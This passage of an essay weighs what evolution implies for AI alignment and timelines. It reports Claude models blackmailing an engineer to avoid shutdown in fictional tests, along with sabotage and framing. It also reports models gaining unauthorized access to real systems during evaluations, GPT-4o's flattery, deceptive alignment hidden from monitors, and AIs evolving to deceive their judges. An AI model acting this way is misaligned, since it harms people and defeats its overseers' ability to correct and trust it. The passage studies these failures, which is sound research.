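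In a footnote, S.K. observed that humans evolved in tribes and have an inborn drive to do what their group approves of. This drive probably helps children absorb the group's morals. A new network doesn't have it, so even if SGD resembles learning in the brain, the same lessons may have different results.

S.K. also mentioned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users because its training rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's published rules forbade it. In that case OpenAI did get what it trained for, but not what it wanted. Barnett and colleagues counted flattery and other AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail and antisemitism, as human failings and saw no sign of alien motives. S.K. thought GPT-4o's obsession with spirals was alien, and added that human motives would not be very reassuring either, since humans have committed genocide.

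### The same bottleneck, opposite conclusions

Both sides build on the fact that a small genome has to specify how to grow a much larger brain. Barnett and colleagues conclude that evolution had only coarse control over human motives. Developers can adjust every parameter directly, so they should have much closer control over an AI's motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that the bottleneck helped to make some people good. Human ancestors needed to look like good friends, but genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying was safe, so making people who really were friendly was a simpler solution. They argue that the same pressure made some people care about honesty for its own sake. SGD has far more room and is under less pressure to find simple solutions, so it could produce an AI that sounds honest in every training example without caring about honesty.

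These conclusions are compatible, because one is about behaviour in training and the other is about the motives behind it. SGD may control the behaviour very closely without determining the motives. But the story about friendship is speculative, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. They also note that many other animals are not friendly in this way, although their genes face a bottleneck too, and they concede that SGD has some bias towards simple solutions. We cannot learn from human evolution how strong that bias is in neural networks, or whether it favours sincere honesty.

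### What trained systems do

In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a network can learn the wrong goal. They trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the network often ignored it and ran to the end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels largely fixed the problem. The experiment confirmed that SGD can produce the kind of failure described in the fifth step, but the network was far simpler than a modern language model.

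Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a more serious failure in Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one fictional test, Claude was managing a company's email when it learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes tried to blackmail him. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then averaged their rates of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes. The tokens in the table below are the word fragments that language models process.

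| Added training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas, even though Claude never had to act in a dilemma of its own in the advice examples. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it can hide a problem from developers without solving it.

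The quality of the advice mattered. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers.

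Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the original problem came mostly from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats. When Claude had to act on its own, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned about AIs from the text it was first trained on, probably including science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

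The results are awkward for both sides. If developers simply got what they trained for, thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas should have cut the rate by more than a third. But 3 million tokens of advice changed behaviour in very different situations, so the way developers train an AI clearly matters. The bad behaviour also probably came from human writing about AI, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view better than the idea of alien drives. Even so, the researchers called several of their results surprising, so they could not yet reliably predict what an AI would learn from a given set of examples.

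Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, gave a less hopeful assessment of alignment training in general. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some methods generalize much better than others.

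Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found ways to improve scores on public benchmarks for all ten categories of alignment failure it tackled. Training can improve a test score without fixing the wider problem, so such gains are most convincing when they also appear on tests that weren't used to choose the fix.

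Failures have also occurred outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic blamed security mistakes, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that training had not reliably taught the models to put avoiding harm ahead of finishing a task, but they are not evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

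Experiments like these can show which kinds of training carry over to new situations, and they already provide evidence against the most confident claims on each side. They cannot show that the same methods will work on much more capable systems, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know whether they will. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thought that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

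Good behaviour in tests also cannot rule out deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system would behave well too. Researchers can look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason the interpretability team now puts more effort into directly monitoring activity inside the network.

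## Does evolution's slow search tell us how soon engineers can build human-level AI?

Evolution gives us some reason to think that engineers can build human-level AI, but little help in working out when. The optimistic argument is that a process without foresight produced human intelligence, so people with foresight should manage it with far less trial and error. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put it roughly like this:

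1. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared building human-level AI to building aircraft. Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly.

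In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments for the second step. The first is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be very hard, so engineers will find their own solution. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. The first argument requires an independent reason to trust engineers' ingenuity, and anyone who trusts it enough doesn't need the example of evolution. The second would take an enormous amount of computation. Both also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

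### What if we were lucky?

Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it happened. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence can't show, at least in any simple way, whether intelligence evolves easily or by a fluke.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour theories on which more observers exist.

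Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, this was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of heads. With self-indication as well, the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then makes the odds even.

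The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the optimistic argument, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers. In the example above, it makes easy evolution 10^1000 times more likely, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Some philosophers find it suspicious that so strong a conclusion needs so little evidence. The assumption also implies that if you give any chance to there being infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that there are.

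If we assume only self-sampling, we need evidence that observers would not be bound to see. Octopuses provide some. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from humans. Our existence did not require any of this, so it suggests that complex brains can evolve from simple ones without extraordinary luck. But octopus brains may work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence. The common ancestor also had neurons already, and evolving those may have required the luck.

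The timing of humans' appearance makes it unlikely that evolution depended on a long series of flukes. Suppose that evolution had to complete n hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction x of the habitable period is about x^n. If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, humans appeared about 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or about 21%, of the successful planets would have finished that early. With a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have. The same model suggests at most one hard step since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

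The evidence would still fit if evolving intelligence required a few extremely hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our appearance that intelligence is probably rare. We know of no reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it usually took much less time, we would expect to have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes much longer, and that we were lucky.

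Shulman and Bostrom judged that selection effects weaken the optimistic argument but don't defeat it. Their evidence is most useful for the period after the first nervous systems evolved, which is probably the most relevant period for AI because engineers don't have to reinvent cells or metabolism.

### Counting evolution's computation

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to use comparisons with biology to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered several estimates of the computation needed to train it. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history.

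Cotra assumed that the typical animal over that period was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. The calculation, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes, has three steps:

- 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second each = 10^25 operations per second;
- 600 million years = 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16;
- 10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

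Without the rounding, the total would be about 2 × 10^41. The worms matter because there are so many of them. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations per second for a human brain, the 7 billion people alive when she wrote did about as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years. Estimates of the nematode population range from 10^20 to 10^22, so the choice of estimate alone could raise or lower the total tenfold.

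Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate, based mostly on insects. They assumed 10^25 neurons over a billion years and calculated that simulating this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The figure of 10^31 looks like a slip, because their simplest neurons need about one operation per second, which gives 10^34 operations per second. The lower total would then be 3 × 10^41, close to Cotra's.

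Sempere objected that these estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the player, and a rerun of evolution would need surroundings for its animals to sense and act on. He did not know how much this would add, but it could easily be a lot, because Cotra allowed each worm only 10,000 operations per second. If simulating the soil and smells around a worm took a hundred times that, the total would rise to about 10^43 operations.

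Engineers, however, would not have to copy nature exactly. Shulman and Bostrom thought that a simple artificial world, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a realistic one. Much of evolution was also unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep arising. They thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, but saw no good way to choose between these figures. If intelligence on Earth was a fluke, the computation needed would rise again, because a rerun would have to simulate many planets to be likely to succeed.

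Actual training runs use much less computation than the evolution anchor. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth over six years gives about 2 × 10^26 operations for the largest runs of 2026. The evolution anchor is about 500 trillion times larger, so only a huge error in the extrapolation would change the comparison. Training runs would need another 26 years of growth at the same rate to reach the anchor.

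### Is the evolution anchor any use?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach of using biology to predict when human-level AI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that engineers inventing and training an AI will use it in a way that has almost nothing in common with natural selection.

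He was directly criticizing an older estimate of about 10^43 operations, which he remembered someone posting online around 2006. He thought it was bound to be too high because rerunning evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and researchers keep learning more about how to do it. Gradient descent had already made it possible to search with much less computation.

Defenders of Cotra's report replied that the anchor was a rough upper bound, not a best guess. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. She reasoned that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and answered that an upper bound is worthless if the method would not work at any price. He suspected that scaling up the language models of the time would stop helping not far beyond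 GPT-3.

That answer is weaker against the evolution anchor than against Cotra's estimates for neural networks, because evolution is known to have worked at least once. Evolution may still have needed luck or a rich environment, so even 10^41 is not a safe upper bound. A bound so far above what developers can afford would also barely narrow down the date.

Cotra's forecast did turn out to be too cautious. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review by Alexander, she gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. In his 2026 review, Alexander traced most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. The evolution anchor was not the main reason, since he found that dropping all the anchors except one comparison with a single human brain would barely have changed her forecast.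 Against Yudkowsky, he noted that progress since 2020 had come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky had expected.

Alexander put the current range of forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. He also described Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which allowed for AIs improving AI and gave a median date of 2043. The same model gives 2030 when updated with more recent data on computing power and algorithms, with no new evidence from evolution.

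### Why did human progress speed up?

People have also used evolution to predict how suddenly AI will improve. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and humans then went from stone tools to spacecraft with little further genetic change. Some writers expect SGD to produce a system that likewise learns much faster than SGD can train it. In 2022 Nate Soares called this the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's general abilities during which its alignment fails.

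Pope, whose objections to the analogy for misalignment appeared in the same essay, thought the human jump had a particular cause. In other species, he argued, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes accumulate. Human culture let learning outlive the learner. He gave a rough calculation of how much difference this made:

- a brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation;
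- if culture preserves 1 part in 10,000 of this, about 120,000 updates survive;
- natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture is about 100,000 times faster.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thought the brain's updates were probably worth more. Nobody has measured this, and selection in a large population can in principle gain many bits of information in a single generation. The share of learning that culture preserves is also a guess. The calculation shows how a very large jump could have happened but doesn't establish its size.

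Pope then argued that AI training has no such reserve of wasted learning. A developer who copied evolution would train a learner for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Real developers put most of their computation into a single large run and keep the result. Pope doubted that OpenAI's preparatory experiments for GPT-4 together used as much computation as the final run. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but with so much more computation than the last one that reusing the old work would save little.

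He did not rule out rapid progress, since AIs might speed up AI research or collect their own training data much faster than people could. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave developers time to test their alignment methods.

Critics disputed Pope's account of human history. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, and monkeys have brain cells that respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. If passing on learning was so valuable and brains could already do it, it is strange that this ability hadn't already evolved further. Perhaps the important change was that ideas and techniques began to spread and compete in a second process of selection, and people could combine discoveries that no single brain would have made. In that case the jump depended on more than the amount of learning each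 generation passed on, and we can't be sure that AI development has no equivalent. But copying a parent's behaviour is much less powerful than explaining in words why it works, so a modified version of Pope's explanation may still be correct.

Critics also pointed out that AI systems still lose much of what they learn. If a person explains something new to a language model and then opens a fresh conversation, the model no longer has the explanation. Saved notes can help, but the model's parameters usually stay the same. This lost learning looks like the kind of reserve that Pope said was missing, although nobody knows how much faster AI would improve if developers could use it.

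The two routes to rapid progress that Pope accepted also resemble culture, because in both the work of one generation of AIs improves the next. If many copies of an AI could do the work of human researchers at high speed, they might accelerate research by several orders of magnitude. Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect a jump in AI merely because humans had one, but it does not show that progress will be smooth. Measurements of how much AIs speed up AI research are better evidence on that than human prehistory.

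### Search with foresight

Some AI systems now combine selection with a designer that is not blind. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model replaces random mutation. It receives some of the best programs found so far, with their scores, and proposes changes. Another program runs and scores each new version, and the best become the starting point for further changes. This is cumulative selection, but the model can draw on what it has learned about programming and change several parts at once, which random mutation could not be expected to do usefully.

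AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when a well-known method from 1969 is applied twice. It also sped up part of the software used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting training time by about 1%. These results show that informed variation can make selection practical on problems where random changes to a program would nearly always break it. However, AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the results, and its language model had already learned from a vast amount of human work, so its search, unlike evolution's, did not start from nothing.

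The next step would be AIs that design whole new AIs. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asked whether selection would still improve them. In a natural population without mutation, it must. Average fitness rises in each generation by

variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

which is never negative. Harmful mutations can cancel the gain, but most mutations are small. An AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it.

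Harris therefore modelled AI designs as a branching tree. Each program has some probability of designing each possible successor, and the process never returns to an earlier design. People do not control which successors a program designs, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants. The model defines this amount as the program's fitness. It does not guarantee progress. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each is slightly worse than the last, fitness falls towards zero because selection has no alternatives to choose from.

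The programs that succeed in the long run are those whose later descendants do well, even if their immediate successors do not. Harris proved that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, whose descendants keep the same design. Locked copies allow a good design to survive while other lineages experiment.

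High fitness is not necessarily good for people. If human judges decide which AIs get more computing power, and an AI's fitness depends on both its real ability and how well it deceives them, the model predicts that both traits will evolve. Harris suggests using objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. That would remove the reward for deceiving a judge, but many things people want from AI are hard to turn into such a task. The model leaves out AIs that change their designs in response to what people do, so it does not cover a system that works out how its successors will be tested and designs them to pass.
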